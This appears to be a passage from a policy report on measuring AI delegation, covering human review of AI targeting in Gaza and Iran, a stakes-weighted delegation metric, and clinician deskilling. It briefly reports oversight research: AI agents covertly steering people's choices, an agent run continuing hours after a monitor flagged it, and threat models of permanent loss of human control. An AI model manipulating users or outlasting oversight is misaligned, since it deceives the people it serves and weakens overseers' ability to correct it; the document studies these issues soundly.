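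Cooper's description may well be accurate. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* notes that the site still went through several stages of human review involving lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Each of them could have read the file carefully and approved it, because the file was wrong. Asking how old the newest image anyone had looked at was would have been more useful. Targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite pictures, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

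### Four candidate measures

An armed force could calculate four measures from its own records:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | How long a person with the power to refuse spends on a suggested target before approving it | A short look may be enough if others checked carefully, and a long one doesn't help if the file is wrong |
| Approvals per person per day | How many targets one person approves | One signature may cover a list of fifty targets |
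| Share of suggestions rejected | How many suggested targets reviewers dismiss at each stage | It is as ambiguous as any override rate, and a loose cut-off raises it |
| Share of engagements with no approval | Attacks in which nobody approved the particular target before the weapon struck | It is zero if somebody signs every file unread |

The last measure, which most people have in mind when they worry about "killer robots", needs the most careful definition. A soldier may launch a drone that searches an area for an hour and attacks any vehicle matching a description. The soldier approved the launch, but the drone selected the vehicle, so this attack should count as having no approval. Defences against incoming missiles need a separate count, because without automatic fire there may be no defence at all.

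### Twenty seconds

The best-known figure for time per approval comes from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published in April 2024. His sources told him that Lavender, an AI system, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the Israeli army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers had general permission to adopt its lists and did not have to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone.

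Longreads (2024) reproduced a passage in which one source said the human role was often only that of a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. A later article in +972 Magazine attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in the plural. The figure may therefore reflect one person's habit or a common practice, and nobody has published a log that would show which.

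Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, which two reviewers could get through in under three weeks. Five minutes each would take about 3,100 hours, or three to four weeks for a team of 25. An army at war can find 25 people, so a shortage of staff can't explain such a short check on its own. (Five minutes is still very little for a decision to kill someone, and the army may never have considered a strike on many of those listed.)

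The reported check also could not have caught the reported errors. +972 put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, which would be 3,700 people if it held for the whole list. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives examples such as a man with the same name as a Hamas member, or someone who had inherited a phone number. Checking that the target is male would not reveal that a man had been misidentified, so the catch rate for these errors would be close to zero.

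According to the Inquirer, the army replied that the system's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Both accounts could be true, since an officer who signs after 20 seconds still has formal authority.

People had also widened the policy on who could be targeted. According to Fortune (2024), Israel had previously allowed assassinations only of people it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior Hamas operatives, but Lavender's lists included low-ranking members. That policy change was not delegation to AI, but it may have contributed as much as the software to the queue of files that officers rushed through.

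### Twenty people

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examined how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise. She reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the US military's cell in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the military's most efficient ever. Army leaders hoped units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

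If 20 people had to meet that goal, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 24 seconds from each of three people in turn. Probasco doesn't say that a cell this small would have to meet it. Rejections matter as a measure because a cell that dismisses 900 suggestions an hour and approves 100 is doing something very different from one that approves 950, though both would meet the goal of 1,000 decisions.

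The comparison of the 20-person cell with the 2,000-person cell concerns output. Senior officers judged the project by how efficient targeting became, and the study gives no count of wrong targets for either cell. Live fire in the exercises was against practice targets, so the exercises were unlikely to include a case like a school on a former military site. The count of 20 also leaves out analysts elsewhere who had classified the sites on the map, and the Minab error began with that kind of work.

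### Speed and planning

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy is most useful when people are least able to check it, such as when decisions are urgent or communications fail. Automation bias is also strongest in these conditions. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

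CSIS takes the opposite view and says that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour. It quotes Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, as saying that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Analysts' attention was also limited under the older process. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), described to Congress analysts watching drone video for sixteen hours a day.

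Cukor's figures allow a rough test of the claim. If software did all the collecting, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets and still spend about three times as long analysing each one. CSIS also cites an official who said that language models make targeting another five times faster. If the two gains multiply, staff handle fifty times as many targets, and the time for each falls to 2% of the old total, less than the 3% they once spent on analysis alone. Cukor was surely giving a loose estimate, but past some point the same staff can only go faster by spending less time analysing each target.

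The published pace of strikes in Iran doesn't show that the US military had reached that point. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day. Reviewing each for one person-hour would take about 72 people, which a large headquarters could manage. The opening attack was harder to review. According to Berliner Zeitung, staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 targets within days, when they once had weeks or months for such work. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school.

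Defenders of fast targeting can also argue that the final approval is the wrong place to look for human judgement. Commanders exercise it when they write the rules of engagement and set a campaign's goals, and a launch crew can't reopen the intelligence on each target. This argument has considerable merit. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, broadened the categories of target and ended a programme meant to reduce civilian harm. These were human decisions with large effects, and measuring seconds per approval would miss them all. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, adds that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory.

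But a rule of engagement can only specify what kinds of things soldiers may attack. Somebody still has to establish that a particular building is one of them, and judgement about the campaign can't settle that. The time available depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, while the school had stood behind its own walls for about nine years. When there is no time to check a planned target, the reason is usually a deadline that somebody chose. Armed forces should therefore report the measures separately for planned and fleeting targets.

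After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function probably makes another strike like the one in Minab less likely, but it may also lead staff to rely even more on Maven for checks they had wrongly assumed it was already making.

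### What the rules require

US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) criticises this phrase as undefined and adds that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly said that officials can waive or quietly revise such directives.

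The word "appropriate" doesn't specify a minimum amount of checking, so an auditor can't tell from logs alone whether a strike met the requirement. Before an operation, commanders could state how much checking they consider appropriate for each type of target, such as one image from the past month and review by two analysts for a building. An auditor could then count the strikes that fell below that standard.

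A bipartisan bill proposed in July 2026 is a little more specific. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, with an exemption for missile defence. Because of the "or", supervision without approval might be enough. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, and inspectors could count how often they did so. But the rule might not have saved the school, because as far as anyone has reported, people made the old database entry. The rule would also need to require that the source be recent.

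International rules are further off. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its Seventh Review Conference considered an expert group's "elements for an instrument" in Geneva in November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Seven countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large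 arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

Even a strong treaty could leave out the systems for which there is the most public evidence of delegation. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other groups, defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data instead of human input. Lavender and Maven suggest targets for people to approve, so they could fall outside this definition. An army could then comply fully with the treaty even if its officers approved every suggestion without reading it.

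### What outsiders could check

Armed forces have both good and bad reasons to keep targeting records secret. One good reason is that an enemy who knew what triggers a suggestion could avoid or imitate it. By September, the Pentagon still hadn't released its inquiry into Minab, which had been all but complete for months. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that leaders of the congressional committees that oversee defence didn't know how the military was using AI in Iran. One committee member, Rob Wittman, said he was confident that there was a human in the loop, but his statement gives the public little information beyond who holds formal authority.

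Delegation would be hardest for foreign inspectors to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured the neutrons given off by warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. AI systems offer no such physical measurement. It is even harder to verify whether a person reviewed a target, since the weapon strikes the same way in either case and the army being inspected keeps the only log. Fujimoto and Benz see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreed limits. For example, rival armies might describe their review procedures to each other.

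Allies and legislators are better placed to measure delegation. NATO countries already use Maven, and a government could demand access to the review records in return for contributing aircraft to a joint campaign, though the software can restrict what each user sees. A legislative committee could receive summary figures in closed session, such as median review times, rejections at each stage and the age of the newest image behind each strike. Maven may already hold much of this data, because Probasco describes it as carrying requests from analysts through decision-makers to firing units and then storing damage reports. If records are too sensitive to share during a war, an army could deposit cryptographic hashes of them with a parliament or court, so that a later inquiry could detect any changes.

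Inspectors would learn the most about errors by sampling decisions after the fact. Inspectors with security clearance could draw 300 of the 13,000 targets at random and have a separate team decide each one again. If 1% of the 13,000 were wrong, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. The team would need all the information the military had at the time, because the file on the school alone would probably persuade them too. It should also decide a sample of the rejected suggestions again. The inspectors' independence matters as much as their clearance, and officials told Allam that the administration had fired inspectors general.

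Outsiders can examine some strikes without permission. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack on the school was a war crime, and that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Commercial satellite images were enough to show the walls and the football pitch. But outsiders examine the strikes that killed the most people or drew the most attention, so their findings can't give an error rate for a whole campaign.

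Planting a false target in a real war would be unethical, but it would be safer in exercises like the 18th Airborne Corps', which begin with simulations. Organisers could add a clinic to the simulated map, list it in the database as a barracks, include a recent image that shows ambulances outside, and see at which stage, if any, somebody takes it off the target list.

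## Can the separate measures be combined into one figure?

A catch rate from a military exercise or a benefits office describes one kind of error in one place. A figure for a whole organisation or country has to combine many streams of decisions, and in an unweighted average, a million deleted posts would count far more than two thousand cancelled benefits. One way to combine them is the *effective delegated share*, the share of consequential decisions, weighted by stakes, in which a wrong AI output would go uncorrected.

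To calculate it, an analyst sorts decisions into streams, each made up of decisions of one kind that go through the same process, such as a bank's loan refusals. Stream $i$ has $n_i$ decisions with stakes $s_i$ each, and its reviewers have a catch rate of $c_i$. The effective delegated share is

$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i s_i\,(1-c_i)}{\sum_i n_i s_i}$$

The product $n_i s_i$ is the total at stake in a stream, and $1-c_i$ is the share of wrong AI outputs that its reviewers let through. If a stream has no reviewer, or if officials sign every file unread, $c_i$ is zero and everything at stake counts as delegated. Decisions that people make without AI count in the denominator but not the numerator, because there is no AI output to correct.

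Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has only three streams:

| Stream | Decisions | Stakes each | Total stakes | Signed off? | Catch rate | Stakes delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post removals | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | No | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Loan refusals | 50,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | Yes | 0.1 | 900,000 |
| Benefit terminations | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 | Yes | 0.6 | 400,000 |

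Weighted by stakes, 33% of decisions have no sign-off, but the effective delegated share is 77%, so counting only the decisions without sign-off would miss more than half of the delegation.

Without weights, the two figures are 95% and 99%, because nearly all the decisions are post removals. If benefits officials stopped checking altogether, the unweighted share would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, while the weighted share would rise from 77% to 97%.

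The formula leaves out how often the AI is wrong. Software that errs once in 10,000 cases and has no reviewer still has a delegated share of 100%. To estimate harm, an analyst also has to multiply each stream by its error rate.

The catch rate also counts only errors that people stop. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers approved 86% of them, but only 10% got past both the testers and the automated check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, proposes that AI developers measure the whole system by counting the planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor human reviewers stop. That figure is the better guide to harm, while a figure based on people alone is more useful for judging whether people still control the outcome.

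### How much the weights matter

Nobody can look up the stakes of a decision, and reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of ten. A bank might value a refused loan by the interest it gives up, while an applicant who needed the money to replace his van may lose his livelihood. Changing one weight at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Share with no sign-off | Effective delegated share |
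|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 77% |
| A post removal matters ten times as much | 83% | 94% |
| A loan refusal matters ten times as much | 8% | 87% |
| A benefit termination matters ten times as much | 8% | 49% |
| Every decision matters equally | 95% | 99% |

The effective share is a weighted average of the streams' miss rates (100%, 90% and 40%), so it must be between 40% and 100%, and the weights determine the exact figure.

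The money at stake is the easiest weight to collect, but it would make a poor family's benefit look trivial beside a company's overdraft. An analyst could instead use the time a person needs to recover from a wrong decision, or ask people who have been through such decisions to rank them. Any of these is defensible if the analyst publishes the weights and shows the result under two or three others. Military and civilian figures are better kept apart, because any weighting of a death in an air strike against a refused loan would determine the result before anyone had measured a catch rate.

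The combined share also depends on the volume of each kind of decision. If platforms removed twice as many posts next year, the share in the example would rise from 77% to 83% even if every reviewer worked exactly as before. Statisticians who measure inflation handle a similar problem by pricing a fixed basket of goods. An analyst could likewise hold the mix of decisions constant to see whether review itself had weakened, and report the effect of the changing mix separately. That effect matters because a country where unreviewed decisions multiply has delegated more, even if no official has become less careful.

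### What a catch rate misses

The officers who reviewed the school in Minab would have had a catch rate of zero for that error whether they studied the file or never opened it, so the formula treats even careful reviewers as absent. How carefully they reviewed it makes no difference to the people affected, but it matters a great deal to whether people could run things without the software, because careful reviewers still know how the decisions are made and could correct them if someone gave them better information.

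It also gives credit for guessing, since a reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random stops half the errors. Subtracting the rate of mistaken overrides, $f$, from the catch rate would reduce her score to zero.

Some errors in a stream are much easier to catch than others. Suppose officials catch 90% of missing signatures but only 10% of misread hospital letters. If 80% of the software's errors are missing signatures, the catch rate is 74%. If an update then fixes most of the missing signatures, so that they make up only 20% of the remaining errors, the catch rate falls to 26%. The stream's delegated share rises from 26% to 74%, even though the software has improved and officials catch each type of error as often as before. Reporting catch rates by type of error would avoid this confusion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14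 metrics for AI companies, suggests recording how severe each defect was and whether staff found it during review, before the work went into use, or only afterwards.

Some decisions have no wrong answer, so a planted-error test would not detect an AI system's influence on them. For example, the system may offer a manager three acceptable plans and present one of them more attractively. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour, though that figure doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway. An organisation could detect this influence by hiding the AI's preference in a random half of cases and comparing the choices.

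A simple tally of caught errors also leaves out timing. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. The tally would count that as a caught error. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the delays from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. A sudden increase in these delays would also show that reviewers were overwhelmed. Anthropic's staff review about 50 cases a week. At that rate, 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear, though the company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

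A catch rate from a test may also overstate what reviewers catch in ordinary work. Apollo has tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the human reviewers behind them. OpenAI listed reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Other industries already accept such tests. American clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions.

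### A range instead of a point

An analyst can still set limits on the figure when the evidence is incomplete. In the example, 33% of decisions have no sign-off, so before any test the figure could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

Ordinary records narrow this range. Suppose loan officers override 2% of the software's recommendations, and an independent check finds that 10% of them are wrong. The officers then catch at most a fifth of the errors, and possibly none. Suppose also that benefits officials stopped 60 of 100 planted errors, which puts their catch rate between about 50% and 70%. Together, these figures put the effective share between 70% and 83%. If benefits officials might catch real errors only half as often as planted ones, the upper limit rises to 92%.

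That result rules out the possibility that only a third of decisions are delegated. But changing a single weight tenfold moved the share to anywhere between 49% and 94%. Agreeing on what is at stake in the decisions would therefore do more to settle the figure than further testing of reviewers.

### Indices that already exist

The AI Delegation Curve is a public index intended to track the percentage of consequential decisions made by AI. According to the developers' description, reproduced in Svelte Themes' *Delegation Curve*, it covers content moderation, algorithmic trading, code generation, customer support, credit, medical diagnostics, law, hiring and education. The index was reportedly 45.8 out of 100 for the second quarter of 2026, up 8.1 points since 2025, according to another edition of that description.

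The developers score each area from three or four indicators, which they take from companies' transparency reports, regulatory filings, surveys and public benchmarks. They rescale each indicator between a historical baseline and a theoretical ceiling, then take weighted averages, first within each area and then across all nine. The rescaling works like this:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{value} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

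Suppose 30% of employers screen applicants with software. With a baseline of 10% and a ceiling of 90%, the score is 25, but with a ceiling of 50%, it is 50. An index of 45.8 therefore does not mean that AI makes 45.8% of consequential decisions, although measuring that share is the project's stated aim. A benchmark can also rise because software has become more capable, even if nobody has let it decide anything new.

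The developers compare their index with the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Any two carbon dioxide readings are comparable because they use the same unit, but delegation does not yet have a standard unit. The index does not include a catch rate or any other measure of review, and its nine areas leave out policing, welfare benefits and war. Still, the developers cite a source for every value they enter by hand, which most surveys do not. A sustained rise in the index probably does mean that AI is spreading in the areas it tracks.

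Another figure comes closer to a share of decisions. For IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), the company's researchers surveyed 2,000 chief executives between February and April 2026. According to Business Today (2026), the executives said that AI made 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, and they expected 48% by 2030. The decisions are typically things like updating prices, allocating stock and rerouting shipments, most of which would carry little weight in an index based on stakes. Chief executives are also unlikely to have counted, and their forecasts have a poor record. In 2024 nearly half expected advanced AI to be mainly a source of growth by 2026, but only 10% said this year that it was. (The comparison is loose, because the question referred to generative AI in 2024 and to AI agents in 2026.)

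Breunig (2025) kept his measures separate in *Delegation is the AI Metric that Matters*, a blog post aimed mainly at people who build AI products. He borrowed four from the history of online shopping: adoption (how many people use AI), frequency (how often they use it), share (for what percentage of their tasks) and assortment (for which kinds of tasks). He added a fifth, posture, which is whether people avoid AI for a task, supervise it or delegate the task completely.

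Frequency and share are more useful as separate measures, because a single percentage would hide whether AI is only replacing existing work or also adding to it. If people use AI more often but for the same share of their tasks, they are doing more tasks in total. For example, an insurer that starts using AI to check a million small claims it used to pay automatically has not taken those decisions away from anyone.

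Posture is the weakest part of the scheme for measuring review. Breunig defines supervision as reviewing the output carefully, but a user who approves everything by reflex would probably also describe himself as supervising. Breunig recommends that people outside the industry watch what experts delegate, reasoning that experts can tell when AI is good enough. Experts' choices are reasonable evidence about the quality of AI, but an official with eighty files to clear may delegate because he is short of time.

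### Who could collect the data

No single party has the data for every term in the formula. Organisations know how many decisions they make and can test their reviewers. AI suppliers can see how customers use their systems, but usually not what customers do with the answers. In January, Anthropic (2026) published measures that included how much autonomy people gave Claude, which it obtained by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts. The people affected know how a wrong decision harmed them, and they are probably the best source for the weights.

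For AI research itself, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that evidence came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues propose adding a short survey to the approval process for major decisions, such as starting a training run. Staff would record what oversight they had exercised and whether AI had generated the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant change. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Because the answers would reveal company strategy, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published only as industry-wide totals.

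Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to draft a reporting standard, with independent examiners checking what companies submit. They doubt voluntary access will be enough. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway.

Whoever collects the data should concentrate testing on the streams with the most at stake. In the example, post removals need no planted errors, because nobody reviews them. If an agency could plant 400 errors in the other two streams, it would get the most precise estimate by putting about 150 among the loans and 250 among the benefit terminations. That would estimate the effective share to within about 2.6 percentage points, assuming the test results carried over to real decisions.

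But if the agency planted 250 cases among 2,000 real terminations, one case in nine would be planted, enough for officials to notice and become more alert. The agency would do better to plant a few dozen and have careful colleagues re-decide several hundred real cases.

The rarest decisions, such as whether to release a new AI model or close a hospital, are too few to yield a catch rate. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals to see whether senior staff override them. If a board rejected all three of three planted proposals, its true catch rate could still be as low as 37%. It would be more informative to publish an account of each decision, including who argued against the AI's proposal and what happened to the objection.

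### Once the figure becomes a target

Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk. They note that Anthropic already reports several such metrics but has not proposed a level at which any of them would trigger limits. A company without a threshold can let its figure rise without acting, but a threshold gives it a reason to change the figure by whatever means is easiest.

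The easiest way to lower the effective share artificially is probably to reclassify decisions. Suppose the bank in the example replaces its software's recommendations with summaries that lead the officer to the same conclusion, and then reports the refusals as human decisions. The effective share falls from 77% to 47%, but nothing changes for applicants. A company could also argue that its decisions have lower stakes, add many harmless decisions that people make themselves, or plant errors too obvious for reviewers to miss.

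A composite index is easier to game if one of its parts has a cut-off. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of cultural disempowerment that includes the share of decisions about what to show people that get meaningful human oversight, weighted by each channel's reach. Oversight counts as meaningful only if a person has authority to override the algorithm and the override rate is above a set minimum. Suppose the minimum is 5% and one platform has 80% of the total reach. If its staff override 49 of 1,000 recommendations, the platform contributes nothing to that part of the index. Two more overrides, justified or not, would raise that part by 80 percentage points. If the measure rose gradually with the catch rate instead, such a small change would not produce such a large gain.

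Outsiders should therefore set the weights, choose the planted errors and decide which streams count. If a bank claims that its software only summarises cases, an auditor could withhold the summaries from a random selection of them and see whether the officers' decisions changed. An agency that lowers its share by hiring more reviewers, or by taking a decision back from the software, has achieved the target's purpose.

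### One figure or several

A single figure is easy to report and hard to ignore, and its authors have to state openly how much they think each decision matters. But an average can stay the same while the decisions behind it change in serious ways. Pistillo and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's finding that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. If AI leads 260 tasks across 100 lines of research with ten tasks each, it could be leading two or three tasks in every line, with people involved throughout, or every task in 26 lines and none in the rest. The total is 26% in both cases, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

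Chan and colleagues also consider their metrics most useful in combination. If a company uses AI in more of its major decisions while defects in AI-generated work increase, the two trends together are alarming, although each alone has innocent explanations. If AI use rose while defects fell, an average of the two could stay flat. The fall in defects may be good news, or it may mean that fewer people are looking for them.

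A company that publishes many indicators can draw attention to whichever one flatters it. A regulator could prevent this by fixing a short list in advance. For each level of stakes, an organisation would report the number of decisions, the share with no sign-off, the range for the catch rate and the reviewer time available per case. It would also list the decisions it reserves for people and every time an AI system made one of them anyway. The effective delegated share could appear beneath these figures as a range, calculated with the same weights each year. Readers who disagree with the weights could then use the figures to calculate their own share.

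## Would the figure show in time that people are losing the ability to take decisions back?

Suppose two benefits offices both report an effective delegated share of 90%. In one, the officials who used to decide claims still work there and handle some by hand every week. The other has dismissed its officials, keeps its files in a format that only the supplier's software can read, and has signed a ten-year contract. The first office could take its decisions back within days, while the second might need a year. The share is the same for both because it measures only how much the software decides now, not how quickly people could take over again.

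*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how delegation could lead to a permanent loss of human influence. Organisations transfer authority over important decisions to AI, people's real influence shrinks, and the practical ways of restoring it disappear. Delegation alone doesn't show that the loss is permanent, since people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, or institutions that can change the arrangement. The delegated share tracks the transfer of authority, but warning people before the loss becomes permanent would require tracking whether they can still reverse it.

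### What taking a decision back requires

People need the skill to make the decision, records that let them redo it, the legal power to overrule the system, and a cost they can bear. An organisation can test each of these:

| Requirement | Test | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Staff decide some cases without the AI, and careful colleagues check a sample | More errors than before the AI arrived |
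| Records | Staff redo 100 old cases without access to the supplier's system | Files that contain a score but not the evidence behind it |
| Legal power | Lawyers draft the order that would suspend the system | The order needs the supplier's consent or a year's notice |
| Tolerable cost | Managers switch the AI off for a day and count the unfinished cases | Urgent cases wait longer than people can manage |

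The agency in the earlier example has 20,000 cases a day and ten reviewers who can each decide 72. If its software stopped, 19,280 cases would pile up on the first day. Suppose 1,000 of each day's cases are urgent because the claimants have no other income. Keeping up with those would take fourteen reviewers. Hiring four more people would raise the largest share of cases that could get a real review from 3.6% to 5.0%, which would barely change the delegated share but would let the agency keep up with urgent cases during an outage.

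A single day without the AI may make working without it look easier than it is, because staff can put off the hard cases and the software will clear the queue the next morning. One day may also be too short to reveal lost skill. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, the agency would need to check about 1,050 cases from before the AI arrived and as many from the test. It could instead withhold the AI from a small random share of cases for several months, which would create little backlog. Either way, it needs to measure its staff's error rate before it installs the software so that it has a baseline.

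### The colonoscopists

A study of colonoscopies comes close to running this test. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it.

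The doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months or so before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a substantial change.

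The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors may miss more growths when they are busier. The true increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

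Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study of the same title. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommended that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

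Budzyń and two co-authors replied in the same issue that their work was meant only to generate hypotheses. They also pointed out that trials judge AI by comparing doctors who have it with doctors who don't, so if the unaided doctors have lost skill, the AI looks better than it is. Suppose doctors with AI find adenomas in 30% of patients. That is a gain of 1.6 percentage points over the Polish doctors' earlier performance, but 7.6 over their later performance. An organisation that keeps only the later figure will think it has more to lose by switching the AI off and taking the decision back.

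A Norwegian trial, by contrast, found no significant loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the change from before to after was not significant in either group.

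The trials conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish trial. They had used the AI for an average of only about 180 examinations each, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after it was removed. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the effect and that there was no established remedy.

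*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reported that trainees taught with AI went on to do better colonoscopies, though it studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is, which seems right.

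How easily the Polish doctors could go back to working without AI depends heavily on whether they lost the skill of finding growths or just the habit of searching for them. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may search properly again after a week without it. A hospital could test this by turning the AI off for a month and measuring how quickly detection recovers.

Habits alone can still do harm if nobody notices that the AI has failed. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers. When those systems later gave wrong answers, the people who relied on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. He advises agencies to test whether staff can detect failures after long use of a system. His article gives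 no figures, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect appears. But a planted-error test in the first month may well overstate how many errors reviewers would catch after two years of using the system.

### Why each handover can be reasonable

A hospital that worries about its staff losing skills can pay for practice days. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will make many organisations stop paying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper human review costs an insurer £5 per claim and saves it £2 in mistakes it would otherwise have to pay for. Patients who never appeal bear the remaining harm. An insurer that drops the reviews saves £3 a claim and can lower its premiums, so its rival must do the same or lose customers. Once both have done so, neither has an advantage, and the trained assessors they could have rehired are leaving the profession. The country loses its assessors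 without anyone having decided that it should, because each insurer acted sensibly on its own.

Kulveit and colleagues add that employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow many rules about it, while few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI systems. States compete too, so a government that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fear falling behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence laws and public opinion. That would erode the legal power to take decisions back as well as the skill to do so.

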